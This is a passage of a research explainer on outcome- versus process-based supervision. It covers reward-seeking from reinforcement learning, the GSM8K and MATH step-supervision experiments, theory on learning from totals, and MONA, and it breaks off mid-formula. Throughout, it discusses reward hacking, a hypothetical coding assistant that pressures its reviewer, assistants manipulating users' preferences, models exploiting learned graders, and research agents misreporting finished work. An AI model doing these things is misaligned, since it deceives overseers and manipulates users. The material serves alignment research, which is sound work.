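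The o3 results come from one training run and mostly short tasks, and the added documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), a researcher writing as vigji tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Reinforcement learning may not produce reward-seeking in every model, though Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model could also mean that the documents did not work well.

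### One objective, several motives

Researchers have begun to ask which features of training make a motive spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring and comparing the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The team tested it on several reinforcement learning set-ups. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

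If a developer runs 10,000 training attempts across 10 environments, a habit that helps in only one environment can earn reward in about 1,000 attempts. With 1,000 environments, it can earn reward in about 10. Reward-seeking, which involves working out what the grader rewards, might help in all 10,000 attempts in both cases. In the mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, as long as training is varied enough. The boundary where it starts to dominate is roughly a straight line on a logarithmic plot, so each tenfold drop in its starting probability requires multiplying the variety by about the same factor.

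More varied training is the usual remedy for inner failures, but in more capable models it could also encourage reward-seeking. In CoinRun, moving the coin around would stop an agent from learning to run to the end of the level. Variety doesn't necessarily lead a more capable model to seek reward, because a general disposition to do what users ask also works in many environments. Reward-seeking has a clear advantage only where the grader rewards something other than what users ask for.

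Where they agree, the starting point may decide. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* examines how the properties a model has before reinforcement learning affect the result, including through "rich-get-richer" dynamics. For example, suppose an assistant initially solves a task out of a wish to help in 6 per cent of attempts, solves it to please the grader in 2 per cent, and fails in the rest. A solution earns 1 and a failure earns 0, so the average reward is 0.08. If the model picks between these three modes by giving each a score, a standard gradient update changes each score in proportion to

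frequency × (reward − average reward)

The motive of helping starts out three times as common as the motive of pleasing the grader and gets about three times the push from training (0.055 versus 0.018), so its lead grows. If the starting frequencies were swapped, pleasing the grader would pull ahead instead. The objective is the same in both cases, and a model that always solves the task is optimal whichever motive it has. The reward also has no effect on motives that never occur, which is why *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* recommends paying attention to what a model tries out during training.

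The instructions a model receives during training can also affect how it generalises, even when the rewards stay the same. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied misalignment that emerges when models learn to reward hack in production training. Højmark and colleagues, summarising this and related work, report that training on overt reward hacking increases misaligned behaviour in situations unlike training. Developers can reduce this effect with inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the hack is acceptable. However, a later study found that models trained this way could still generalise badly.

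A definition of outer alignment that mentions only the rewards and the policies that maximise them cannot distinguish training where the instructions permit a reward hack from training where they don't. It could distinguish them if it counted the instructions as part of what the designers want. Permitting the hack leaves the reward unchanged but brings the designers' stated intention closer to it.

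## What did "outcome-based" mean when it was first contrasted with "process-based"?

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun contrasted outcome-based with process-based machine learning in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), about three years after researchers began discussing outer alignment. They worked at Ought, an applied machine learning lab building Elicit, an AI research assistant for reviewing scientific literature. Their essay explained why the lab preferred to supervise how a system reasons. They called it a reframing of "well-known outer alignment difficulties" and gave most of the credit for any new ideas to Paul Christiano and DeepMind researcher Jonathan Uesato.

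### Final results and supervised steps

Stuhlmüller and Byun placed machine learning systems on a spectrum from outcome-based to process-based. An outcome-based system relies on "end-to-end optimization, with supervision of final results". End-to-end optimisation means adjusting all the parts of a system together so that the whole scores well. A process-based system breaks a task into steps that people can understand, and people supervise the steps directly.

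One of the essay's examples is a system that answers questions. Suppose it has three neural networks. The first, f₁, turns a question into a web search query q. The second, f₂, picks out relevant extracts e from the search results, and the third, f₃, turns these into an answer a. Developers could train the networks in either of two ways:

- outcome-based: change f₁, f₂ and f₃ together to lower a single loss L(a)
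- process-based: change f₁ to lower L₁(q), f₂ to lower L₂(e), and f₃ to lower L₃(a)

In the process-based version, the loss for each step comes from human demonstrations of that step or feedback on it. In the outcome-based version, f₁ could learn to write queries that make no sense to a person, as long as the answers improve. WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answered questions by browsing the web, falls between the two. It had recognisable steps, such as searching, but it learned which queries to write from the ratings of its final answers.

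A system can therefore have separate parts and still be outcome-based. MuZero, which learned to play Go, chess and shogi at expert level, consists of three networks. One looks like a model of the game, because it predicts the next state from the current state and a move. But training adjusts all three together to earn more reward, and Stuhlmüller and Byun pointed out that the predicted states need not correspond to anything a person would recognise.

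### The business adviser

The essay also describes three ways to train an AI system that advises a company on trades, product launches and hiring. At the outcome-based end, developers train a network like MuZero on business returns or other long-term measures, so it learns to choose actions that look good in hindsight. At the process-based end, the system imitates actions that look good in foresight to a human supervisor, who evaluates them thoroughly with the help of AI tools. In between, the system imitates actions that people chose in advance, but when several look similarly good, it picks one using a prediction of the long-term measures. Ought's copy of the essay says this prediction comes from a "black-box predictor".

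Suppose the company is considering four plans, with the following ratings and returns on a scale of 0 to 10.

| Plan | Supervisor's rating in advance | Return a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the product | 8 | 5 |
| Advertise more | 8 | 6 |
| Enter an unfamiliar market | 5 | 8 |
| Hide fees from customers | 2 | 9 |

Training on returns favours hiding the fees. The process-based adviser may recommend either improving the product or advertising more, since the supervisor rates them equally. The adviser in between recommends advertising if its predictor is accurate. If the predictor is wrong, at worst it chooses the less profitable of two plans the supervisor already approves of.

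Process-based training also has a drawback here. The unfamiliar market would have been an honest way to earn more, but the process-based adviser doesn't recommend it because the supervisor couldn't see its value in advance. Stuhlmüller and Byun's AI tools are meant to reduce such losses by improving the supervisor's foresight.

The adviser example distinguishes outcome from process differently than the definition does. The definition contrasts a final result with the steps that led to it, whereas the example contrasts judgement after the consequences are known with judgement before. The coding assistant's reviewer, who judges finished patches before anyone relies on them, gives outcome-based feedback by the definition but, like the process-based adviser's supervisor, judges before the consequences are known.

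### Gradient descent as outcome-based training

Stuhlmüller and Byun wrote that neural networks are "always in the outcomes-based regime to some extent". Gradient descent, the usual way of training them, adjusts every weight to lower the loss of the network as a whole. Nobody decides what a particular weight should do or checks whether it does it.

This is true even of the process-based version of the question-answering system. When developers train f₁ to imitate human search queries, they supervise one step of the larger system. But the query is f₁'s final output, and the developers don't supervise the computation that produces it. Whether feedback counts as process-based therefore depends on which level of the system one is describing.

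By this standard no neural network is purely process-based, and two systems can differ only in how much computation they do between the points that people check. A system of many small networks with readable intermediate results is closer to the process-based end than a single large network that does the whole task. There is no obvious unit for measuring a system's place on the spectrum, and Stuhlmüller and Byun did not propose one.

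### The case for supervising process

The first argument for process-based systems is that they could help AI do tasks whose outcomes are hard to observe. Developers can easily collect data on whether a video keeps people watching, but they would have to wait decades to learn whether a 30-year forecast was right. People already trust some conclusions without seeing results from similar cases. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it. If developers can break long tasks into short steps that make sense separately, people can demonstrate and judge each step without waiting for the outcome.

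The safety argument is about proxies. Nobody knows how to write down a long-term goal such as avoiding side effects that people would dislike if they understood them, so developers reward a proxy instead. If corrupting an institution or tampering with a sensor is the easiest way to raise the score, a capable enough system will eventually do it.

In a process-based system, every component would have a role that people understand, and developers would choose components for how well they fill those roles. No component would be under pressure to raise the overall score by any means available. Stuhlmüller and Byun also expected some benefit for inner alignment, because a network with little computing power and memory has less capacity for knowledge hidden from its overseers.

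Most of this protection comes from keeping the unsupervised computation small. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* (2023), Steven Byrnes suggested that this was the central part of Ought's version of the idea, but doubted that it could work for powerful systems. If a system does a lot of hidden thinking between the steps it reports, developers can only hope that the reported steps are the ones that matter. If it does very little, Byrnes would stop worrying about a sudden betrayal but would doubt that the system could do much useful work.

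### Pressure towards end-to-end training

Stuhlmüller and Byun conceded that developers could almost always improve a process-based system on any single measure by training it end to end. Doing so would change what the components do until nobody could interpret them separately. End-to-end networks had already replaced more structured systems in computer vision and language processing.

They hoped that advanced process-based systems might resist this. One part of such a system could propose a change that improves overall results but makes the system harder to understand. Another part would evaluate the proposal and reject it, because each component must keep a clear role.

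A reader asked why anyone running the system would include that requirement, given the "strong pressure to optimize end-to-end for the outcome metric". The essay gives them no commercial reason to refuse. The reader thought cost was a more promising defence. A company building a robotic arm could combine general-purpose vision and movement networks, which might be much cheaper than training a new network for every robot. Another commenter noted that a system trained only on its results may fail in unfamiliar conditions, which would worry its operators too.

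One commenter also objected that process-based systems might not be easier to understand once they become complex. They thought that knowing what a machine learning system was optimised for might make its failures easier to predict than those of an equally capable program with thousands of lines of human-written code. People's limited time for supervision might then be better spent on specifying the outcome.

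Ought's later paper *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach et al., 2023) predicted that without better tools, outcome-based training would "eventually crush process supervision performance-wise". The team built programs that answer questions about scientific papers through a series of calls to a language model. When a program gave a wrong answer, a developer found the intermediate step that had failed and improved it. On one task, describing the placebo used in a clinical trial, accuracy rose from 25 to 65 per cent.

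This work used "process supervision" in yet another sense. The developers checked steps to repair a program, not to produce a training signal for a model. They always had the correct final answers and used them to decide which programs needed repair. They could explain each change they made, but they were still trying to improve a score on final results.

Commercial research tools did move towards end-to-end training. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) presented an agent trained with end-to-end reinforcement learning to search the web and write long reports, the kind of work Ought had wanted to handle step by step. The system card, *deep research*, explains that another model graded the agent's responses against known answers or lists of criteria. Elicit, by then a company, accepted in *Against RL* that reinforcement learning would succeed at first and fail later, but argued that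 it was an unsafe route to superintelligence.

Stuhlmüller looked back on the essay in *Radically Better Reasoning*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He said he had asked several research agents to analyse about 100 papers, and when he asked how many they had analysed, models replied that they had not done all of them. He blamed outcome-based training, because someone who looked only at the finished report would not have noticed. The anecdote comes from the founder of a competing product, and other causes are possible. To address the problem, Elicit has its agent write a short program that specifies the steps, such as screening every paper, and then runs that program exactly as written. This enforces the process when the system is used, whatever kind of feedback was used to train the underlying models.

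### DeepMind's definition

Seven months after the essay, DeepMind researchers compared the two approaches experimentally. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman et al., 2022) defined outcome-based approaches as those that supervise the final result, and process-based approaches as those that supervise each step of the reasoning, including the last step, which gives the final result.

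A footnote extends the contrast beyond reasoning to any sequence of actions, which people can supervise either by the outcomes it leads to or by judging each action individually. In the experiment, every action was a step in solving a mathematics problem, but the same definition could cover an agent that sends emails or edits files. For such an agent, "outcome" can mean something that happens in the world after it acts.

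Uesato and colleagues' definition is narrower than Ought's because it concerns only feedback. It doesn't require a system to be made of small, understandable parts. All the models in the experiment were large neural networks that wrote out their solutions, but much of their computation was hidden.

The paper also separates this contrast from three more familiar ones, including the one between supervised learning, in which a model imitates examples, and reinforcement learning. Imitating human reasoning is usually process-based, while rewards in reinforcement learning usually depend on results. But reinforcement learning is process-based if developers reward each step separately, and supervised learning is outcome-based if the model imitates only conversations that users rated highly. Whether training is process-based or outcome-based therefore depends on the whole procedure that produces the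 data, which may not be visible in the training code.

Another distinction is between strong supervision, which usually means feedback on intermediate steps, and weak supervision, which covers only the end result. Someone rating an intermediate step might judge its reasoning, or might wait and rate it by how things turned out. Both are strong supervision, but the second is outcome-based. For example, the coding company could give the assistant a separate score for every line of a patch and still base all the scores on whether the reviewer merged it.

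A model that writes out its reasoning has not necessarily received feedback on it. Every model in the experiment wrote out its steps, including those that received feedback only on their answers. Written steps make process-based feedback possible because people can read and judge them, but Uesato and colleagues cautioned that they do not necessarily represent the reasoning inside the network.

### The experiment

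The researchers used a language model with 70 billion parameters and GSM8K, a set of school math problems whose answers are all whole numbers. The error rates date from 2022 and don't reflect how current models perform, but the comparison shows what the definition meant in practice.

The most process-based method trained the model to imitate solutions written by people. The most outcome-based method showed the model five worked examples, had it generate 96 solutions to each training problem, trained it on those with the right final answer, and repeated the cycle. Apart from the five examples, this method used only the final answers, which provided one to four tokens (short pieces of text) of human-supplied information per problem, compared with hundreds in a written solution.

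The team measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of test problems that a model gets wrong. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems whose solutions contain at least one wrong step. Human raters checked 200 correctly answered problems for each model. In one solution they marked as flawed, the model multiplied six by two and correctly found that a man who uses six face masks a day uses 12 in two days, but its explanation included the statement "there are 2 days in a day".

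When each model generated 96 solutions and chose its most common answer, the outcome-based model, trained on answers alone, got almost as many problems right as the process-based one. Its final-answer error was 23.5 per cent, compared with 22.3 per cent. But more of its correct answers relied on faulty steps, with a trace error of 19.8 per cent compared with 11.4 per cent.

The size of the difference in trace error is uncertain because the raters often disagreed about which solutions were flawed. If a flaw counts only when both raters found it, the rate is 7.9 per cent for the outcome-based model and 4.8 per cent for the process-based model. If one rater is enough, the rates are 31.7 and 18.0 per cent. The outcome-based model also did worse when the researchers used a better way of choosing answers.

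### Two kinds of reward model

The better method used a reward model, a second network that scores solutions. The team trained two kinds, both of which give a score after every step. They differ in the label that the network learns to predict:

- **Outcome-supervised reward model:** a step's label is "correct" if the solution's final answer turned out to be right.
- **Process-supervised reward model:** a step's label is "correct" if people found no major mistake in the solution up to that point.

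In the face-mask solution, the outcome label is "correct" for every step because the answer is 12. If the raters consider the mistake in the second step major, the process label is "incorrect" from that step on. When a solution starts well but ends with a wrong sum, even its sound first step gets the outcome label "incorrect".

The outcome-supervised model agreed with the process labels 85 per cent of the time and with the outcome labels only 77 per cent of the time, although it was trained on outcome labels. Uesato and colleagues suspected that it was easier for the model to recognise a correct step than to work out the answer itself.

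Part of this gap could arise even if the network checked no reasoning. Suppose that after a sound first step, the model reaches the right answer 70 per cent of the time. The best guess for the outcome label is then "correct", which matches the outcome label in 70 per cent of cases and the process label in all of them. But the researchers found the same pattern when they looked only at the last step, after which no more mistakes can occur. At that point the two labels differ only if the answer is right but the reasoning is faulty, so the network must have given lower scores to some of these solutions.

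The researchers used the reward models to choose among 96 solutions. In one version, they also used the outcome-supervised model during training to keep only the solution it scored highest for each problem, instead of every solution with the right answer.

| Training | Reward model used to choose answers | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | None | 23.5% | 19.8% |
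| Human-written solutions | None | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right answers only | Outcome-supervised | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome-supervised | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Process-supervised | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Solutions scored highest by the outcome-supervised model | Outcome-supervised | 13.8% | 5.5% |

The version in the last row is hard to classify. Apart from the five worked examples, people supplied only final answers. Uesato and colleagues list its final-answer error as a result of outcome-based supervision, but they attribute its low trace error to a reward model that had learned to imitate process-based feedback. The method is outcome-based if the definition concerns the information people provide, but at least partly process-based if it concerns what raises the model's training score, since sound steps raise that score.

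The process-supervised reward model was not purely process-based either. The researchers had step labels for only 1,560 solutions, so they started its training from the finished outcome-supervised model. The people who labelled the steps could see a reference solution, and their instructions defined major mistakes partly by outcome, including any step that had to be undone to reach the correct solution. Later research on step-level rewards has continued to mix process and outcome information.

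### Mathematics as a favourable case

Uesato and colleagues expected outcome-based and process-based feedback to agree more closely in mathematics than elsewhere. A wrong step in a calculation usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding right answers also tends to reward sound reasoning. This may be why the outcome-supervised model learned to recognise good steps at all.

In other settings, bad behaviour can improve the measured result. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a system that manipulates its users into reporting greater satisfaction. Similarly, Pressuring, the coding assistant that bullies its reviewer, gets more patches merged than an assistant that only writes good ones. Nothing in the merge data would train a reward model to mark the pressure as a mistake, and the model might learn to score it highly. The experiment could not test for this because a model solving school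 problems has nobody to manipulate. For the same reason, it could not test Uesato and colleagues' further argument that judging actions individually removes an incentive to tamper with feedback.

They generally advised using outcome-based feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process-based feedback elsewhere. Computer chip designers, for example, can measure a layout's power consumption and area directly, whereas judging each design decision would take detailed expert knowledge. A pupil learning mathematics needs correct steps as well as a correct answer, so a measure that checks only the answer is incomplete even for GSM8K problems.

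## What does "outcome supervision" mean in research on reasoning models?

Uesato and colleagues distinguished outcome supervision from process supervision by whether the feedback is based on the final result or on the steps that led to it. Most later research on reasoning models (language models that work through a problem in writing before answering) distinguishes them by the number of scores. Outcome supervision gives one score to the whole solution, while process supervision scores each step.

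### One score or one per step

Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, describe outcome and process rewards as two kinds of feedback that "differ in granularity". If x is the problem, y is the whole solution and yₜ is its t-th step, they are

- outcome reward: R(x, y), one number for the whole solution
- process reward: r(x, y₁…yₜ₋₁, yₜ), one number for each step, given the steps before it

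Neither formula restricts where the numbers come from.

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, use simple versions of both. Their outcome reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it does not. Their process reward, apart from a penalty for overlong solutions, is

R_process = correct steps / total steps

Suppose four friends buy tickets at £6 each and get £4 off the total. A model works out what they pay:

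1. Four tickets cost 4 × 6 = £24.
2. With the discount, each ticket costs 6 − 4 = £2.
3. The friends pay 24 − 4 = £20.

The answer is right, so the outcome reward is 1. The second step is wrong because the discount applies to the whole group, so the steps score 1, 0 and 1, and the process reward is their average, 2/3.

*The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines an intermediate case, partial supervision, in which the learner gets a correctness label every k steps. Under its definitions, the learner always sees the full solution, and outcome supervision withholds only the labels on the steps.

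Palandye and colleagues trained a very small model, with half a billion parameters, on the GSM8K school maths problems. It reached 63.7 per cent accuracy with process rewards alone and 53.8 per cent with outcome rewards alone. But in a sample of 45 questions, only 22 per cent of the process-trained model's solutions were logically well formed, compared with 40 per cent of the outcome-trained model's. The process-trained model's solutions also tended to be much too long. This is thin evidence that process rewards can produce more correct answers but worse reasoning than outcome rewards.

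### Two baselines for outcome supervision

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, compared the two kinds of supervision on MATH, a set of problems much harder than GSM8K. The team trained reward models based on GPT-4 to score solutions. For the process-supervised model, people labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and nearly always stopped at the first negative step. The labellers knew the correct final answers, so even these step labels were not independent of the outcome.

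The team then had each reward model choose among 1,860 solutions to each test problem. The process-supervised model chose a solution with the right answer 78.2 per cent of the time. The outcome-supervised model did only slightly better than taking the most common answer. The scores are dated, but the design of the comparison still matters for defining outcome supervision.

The two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so the team ran a fairer test with smaller models, using the large process-supervised model in place of human labellers. They labelled the same solutions in three ways. The ticket solution would get these labels, assuming the large model noticed the mistake:

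| Supervision | Label |
|---|---|
| Process | Step 1 correct, step 2 incorrect, step 3 unlabelled |
| Outcome, from the final answer | Correct |
| Outcome, from the large model's view of every step | Incorrect |

Process supervision worked best at every amount of data the team tested. Of the two outcome baselines, using the large model's judgments worked noticeably better than checking final answers.

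Lightman and colleagues were unsure which baseline was right. They called final-answer checking "more explicitly outcome based", but thought the MATH dataset arguably exaggerates its main weakness, accepting right answers reached by wrong reasoning. They considered the large model's verdicts the more relevant baseline but encouraged readers to draw their own conclusions.

Those verdicts are outcome supervision only in the sense that each solution gets a single label. They mark the ticket solution as incorrect because of a step that had no effect on its result. The team's argument that the comparison is fair also relies on this baseline. They reasoned that both kinds of supervision give the same information about a correct solution, namely that every step is correct, but a final-answer check does not establish this.

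The paper also calls process supervision "inherently safer" because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse instead of using results as a proxy for it. The experiments did not test this claim, because the team never used the reward models to train the model that wrote the solutions. That model therefore had no chance to learn to exploit them.

### Learning from totals

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, give a more exact definition. At each of H steps, a system in situation s takes action a and earns reward r. The two kinds of supervision reveal different records of the same attempt:

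- process supervision: s₁, a₁, r₁, …, s_H, a_H, r_H
- outcome supervision: s₁, a₁, …, s_H, a_H and the total R = r₁ + … + r_H

The method in the paper estimates step rewards whose sums best fit the recorded totals, then passes them to an algorithm that needs step rewards. This is like learning prices from receipts that list the goods but show only the sum. Someone with enough varied receipts can predict the cost of a new basket.

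The main theorem is that, under standard assumptions about data coverage, learning from outcomes is no harder statistically than learning from steps, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps. Outcome supervision may need more data, but the extra amount grows as a fixed power of H and not exponentially. "Coverage" means that the recorded attempts include, often enough, the situations and actions that a new policy would reach. With high probability, the error in predicting a policy's value is at most a constant times

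H^(3/2) × √(C · log(N/δ) / n)

Here n is the number of recorded attempts, N is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails. C is the largest ratio, across all pairs of a situation and an action, of the pair's frequency under the policy to its frequency in the data.

The proof limits how far large errors in the estimated step rewards can cancel out in the totals and so escape notice. It relies on situations that many attempts pass through. If the errors before such a situation varied from one route to another, they would show up as errors in the totals.

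Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, show that seeing only totals costs one extra factor of H, which no algorithm can avoid. They also show that the result depends on adding the step rewards. If an attempt succeeds only when every step does, the outcome is a product:

R = r₁ × r₂ × … × r_H

A learner may then need on the order of 2^H attempts, or about a million for 20 steps, because, as with a combination lock, a failure does not reveal which part was wrong. The second baseline in *Let's Verify Step by Step* has this form because one bad step makes the whole solution incorrect, so the 2025 theorem does not cover it. But this exponential growth is a worst case, and in practice that baseline did better than final-answer checking.

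The theorem also assumes a fixed set of recorded attempts. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar positive result for learners that gather their own data, under a coverage condition. But it also constructs a two-step problem in which the number of attempts needed to learn from outcomes grows exponentially with the number of features that determine the reward. With step rewards, the number grows only polynomially.

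The theorem is hard to apply to language models. If each token is an action, the situation is all the text so far. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that covering situations then essentially means covering whole solutions, which is the much stronger requirement their theorem was meant to avoid.

The theorem is about how much data a learner needs to find a policy with high reward, and it assumes that both kinds of supervision reveal the same reward. It also does not show that outcome supervision is as safe as process supervision. If that reward is a poor proxy for what the designers want, the learner can learn the wrong behaviour from either.

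The theorem also does not make a final-answer check equivalent to human step labels. If each correct step in the ticket solution earns 1, the total is 2 out of a possible 3, but a final-answer check gives full marks. The check would give a total in the theorem's sense only if the step rewards were something like 0, 0 and 1, and then even process supervision would not penalise the false second step.

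### Rewards from automatic verifiers

Many developers now train reasoning models with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each final answer. A common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each problem the model writes a group of solutions, and solution i receives reward rᵢ, which is 1 if its answer is right and 0 otherwise. The algorithm then computes

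Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

and applies Aᵢ to every token in the solution. If two of eight solutions are right, every token in those two gets about 1.73 and every token in the others gets about −0.58. If the ticket solution is one of the two, training reinforces its false second step as strongly as its other steps.

When every solution in a group is wrong, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them. Agrawal and colleagues found that this happened on about 42 per cent of MATH problems for a model with seven billion parameters, and on 79 per cent of a harder set. Their method, VeriGate, uses a process reward model, a network that scores individual steps, only when every solution in a group is wrong.

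They limit its use because a model can learn to exploit such scores. When they combined the step scores into one reward and trained directly on it, the scores rose while the rate of correct answers stayed flat. Wrong solutions with high scores tended to be longer and have more steps than other wrong solutions.

This result complicates the claim that process supervision is inherently safer. A learned judge of reasoning has biases that a model can discover, while a program that compares numbers is hard to exploit. But the two graders differ in reliability as well as granularity, so the result does not show that scoring steps is itself the problem. The reward that the model exploited was a single number for each solution, so it is an outcome reward by the granularity definition, even though it was computed entirely from judgements of steps.

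### Step scores computed from final answers

Human step labels are expensive. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) describes a widely used alternative, which is to have a model continue the solution several times from a given step and count how many continuations reach the right answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) gives two ways to turn K continuations into a label:

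- soft label: the share of the K continuations that reach the right answer
- hard label: 1 if at least one of them does, and 0 otherwise

Suppose five of eight continuations ignore the false second step of the ticket solution and arrive at £20. The soft label is 0.625, but the hard label is 1, which marks a false statement as correct. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) object more generally, in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, that a step is not necessarily correct just because a right answer can follow it. The term "process reward model" is ambiguous in the same way. According to *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), some researchers use it for a model that judges whether a step is correct, and others for one that estimates the chance of reaching a correct answer.

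Rewarding a model for its chance of success after each step can even lead it away from the best result. Suppose a model can solve a problem by a familiar route or an unfamiliar one, and currently takes each half the time. The unfamiliar route always works if the model takes the right second step, but it usually doesn't. For the table, we assume that the model takes the best second step on each route.

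| Route | Chance after step 1 | Chance after step 2 | Sum of chances | Sum of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.35 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.45 |

A model rewarded with the sum of the chances of success would choose the familiar route, although the unfamiliar one can succeed every time. Rewarding each change in the chance of success, starting from the initial 0.55, fixes this because the changes add up to the final chance minus the initial one. Jia and colleagues prove a more general result about a step's advantage, which is how much better the step is than the average step a given policy would take at that point. Using any policy's advantages as step rewards preserves the best policy, while using the expected result after each step may not.

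Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, state the exact condition for step rewards to preserve the best outcome. For each history h of an attempt so far, let A_process(h) be the next actions that can lead to the highest total of step rewards, and let A_out(h) be those that can lead to the best expected final outcome. Every policy that maximises step rewards also maximises the final outcome if and only if

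A_process(h) ⊆ A_out(h) for every h

The sum of chances breaks this condition at the first step, where it favours the familiar route.

Wu and colleagues tested the condition in a task where a model pays to consult tools before guessing a hidden target. Models trained on final outcomes behaved most like an optimal planner, while those rewarded only for immediate progress behaved most like a rule that looks one step ahead. The researchers then increased the credit each action received for later progress, on a scale from 0 to 1. Behaviour shifted towards the optimal planner's between 0.5 and 0.7, and violations of the condition disappeared between 0.90 and 0.95. The tasks were small and the researchers wrote the progress scores by hand, so the results may not carry over to learned graders.

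### Whether these scores are process supervision

A step score computed from final results is process supervision under the granularity definition, because each step gets its own score. *SPRM* (2026) uses the term this way. It sorts methods by the source of their "process supervision", and its own method takes solutions for which only the outcome is known and labels each step by estimating how much it contributed.

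Fan and colleagues go further by training a model to check other models' solutions. The checker writes out its thinking, labels each step of the solution and gives a verdict on the whole, but training rewards it only when the verdict is right. Training on 3,200 outcome-labelled examples raised one version's score on ProcessBench from 60.3 to 85.2. This benchmark tests whether models can find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. The checker's training is outcome supervision, but if developers use its step labels to train another model, that model receives process supervision.

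Fan and colleagues expect the method to work less well when the outcome does not depend largely on whether the steps are correct. The gains were smaller on tasks for AI agents, and one model got worse on one of the four sets of tasks.

The number of scores and the source of the information are therefore separate properties:

| Feedback | Number of scores | What determines them | Granularity definition |
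|---|---|---|---|
| Final-answer check | One | The answer | Outcome |
| "Correct" only if every step passes | One | The steps | Outcome |
| Human labels for each step | One per step | The steps | Process |
| Share of continuations that succeed | One per step | Final answers | Process |

In the second and fourth rows, the granularity definition conflicts with a definition based on what is being judged. For example, the fourth row is outcome-based by Uesato and colleagues' definition.

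The company could score each of the coding assistant's actions by how often the reviewer went on to merge the patch. This would be process supervision by the granularity definition, but a message that pressured the reviewer would still earn a high score.

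## When does supervision depend on outcomes in the sense that matters for safety?

Researchers who worry that training will reward AI systems for manipulating people use "outcome-based" in a third sense. They call feedback outcome-based if the score for an action reflects what the action led to in the world, or if training lets later rewards reinforce earlier actions. This doesn't depend on how many scores there are or whether anyone can read the system's reasoning.

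### Approval in place of results

The idea goes back to Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents. Such an agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each action after thinking about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. In chess it would play the moves its overseer thinks are good, which are not always the moves that win. This limits the agent to actions the overseer can recognise as good, but it also means the agent gains nothing from results the overseer did not foresee.

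Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?*, drew heavily on conversations with Christiano and others, and discussed a version of the idea under the name "process-based supervision". Steven Byrnes at first misunderstood what Karnofsky meant, and worked it out only after a 7,000-word exchange of comments. His *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* describes the resulting procedure as a cycle:

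1. The system thinks about what to do next, up to a time limit, with no means of acting on the world.
2. It proposes a step, such as sending a particular email.
3. In a small share of cases, people judge the proposal before anyone carries it out. Training uses their judgement to adjust only the thinking done since the previous step.
4. The system or a person carries out the step, and the cycle starts again.

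Byrnes summarises the rule as "never propagate training signals through a sequence in which real-world actions are taken". Suppose the system thinks unobserved for five hours and then proposes an email. Under Byrnes's rule, this still counts as process-based if the system had no internet access or human contact during those hours. However, *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* would place so much unsupervised computation towards the outcome-based end of its spectrum.

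The procedure targets bad behaviour that starts small and grows because it is rewarded. If flattering a reviewer gets the coding assistant a few more merges, rewarding merges may lead it to try bolder kinds of influence. The extra merges don't reinforce the flattery when the only reward comes from people judging the proposed message before it is sent. Byrnes agrees that the procedure solves this problem. It does not address a system that behaves perfectly throughout training and then acts against its operators.

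### The tampering argument

Uesato and colleagues apply similar reasoning to their example of an assistant that manipulates its users. If training maximises users' total satisfaction, it rewards the assistant for steering them towards preferences that are easy to satisfy, because this raises all their later ratings. If users instead rate each action individually, the assistant may still change their preferences, but the higher ratings that follow reinforce its later actions and not the action that caused the change.

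This argument holds only if the ratings are kept separate during training as well as collected separately. If training maximised their sum, the incentive to change users' preferences would return, even though each rating still judged a single action. One method in Uesato and colleagues' mathematics experiment kept the ratings separate by treating each step of a solution as its own episode. It generated 96 candidates for each step and kept the one that the process-supervised reward model scored highest.

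Developers could instead keep the outcome measure and add a penalty whenever they discover tampering. Uesato and colleagues object that the penalty works only for tampering people can detect, and it is hard to show that a system has changed what its users want. Training against an imperfect detector may also teach a system to evade it.

### Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned these ideas into a training method at Google DeepMind called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system earns a high total reward through an undesired strategy that requires at least two steps.

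In situation sᵢ, the system takes action aᵢ. Training favours the action that maximises one of the following:

- ordinary reinforcement learning: r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …]
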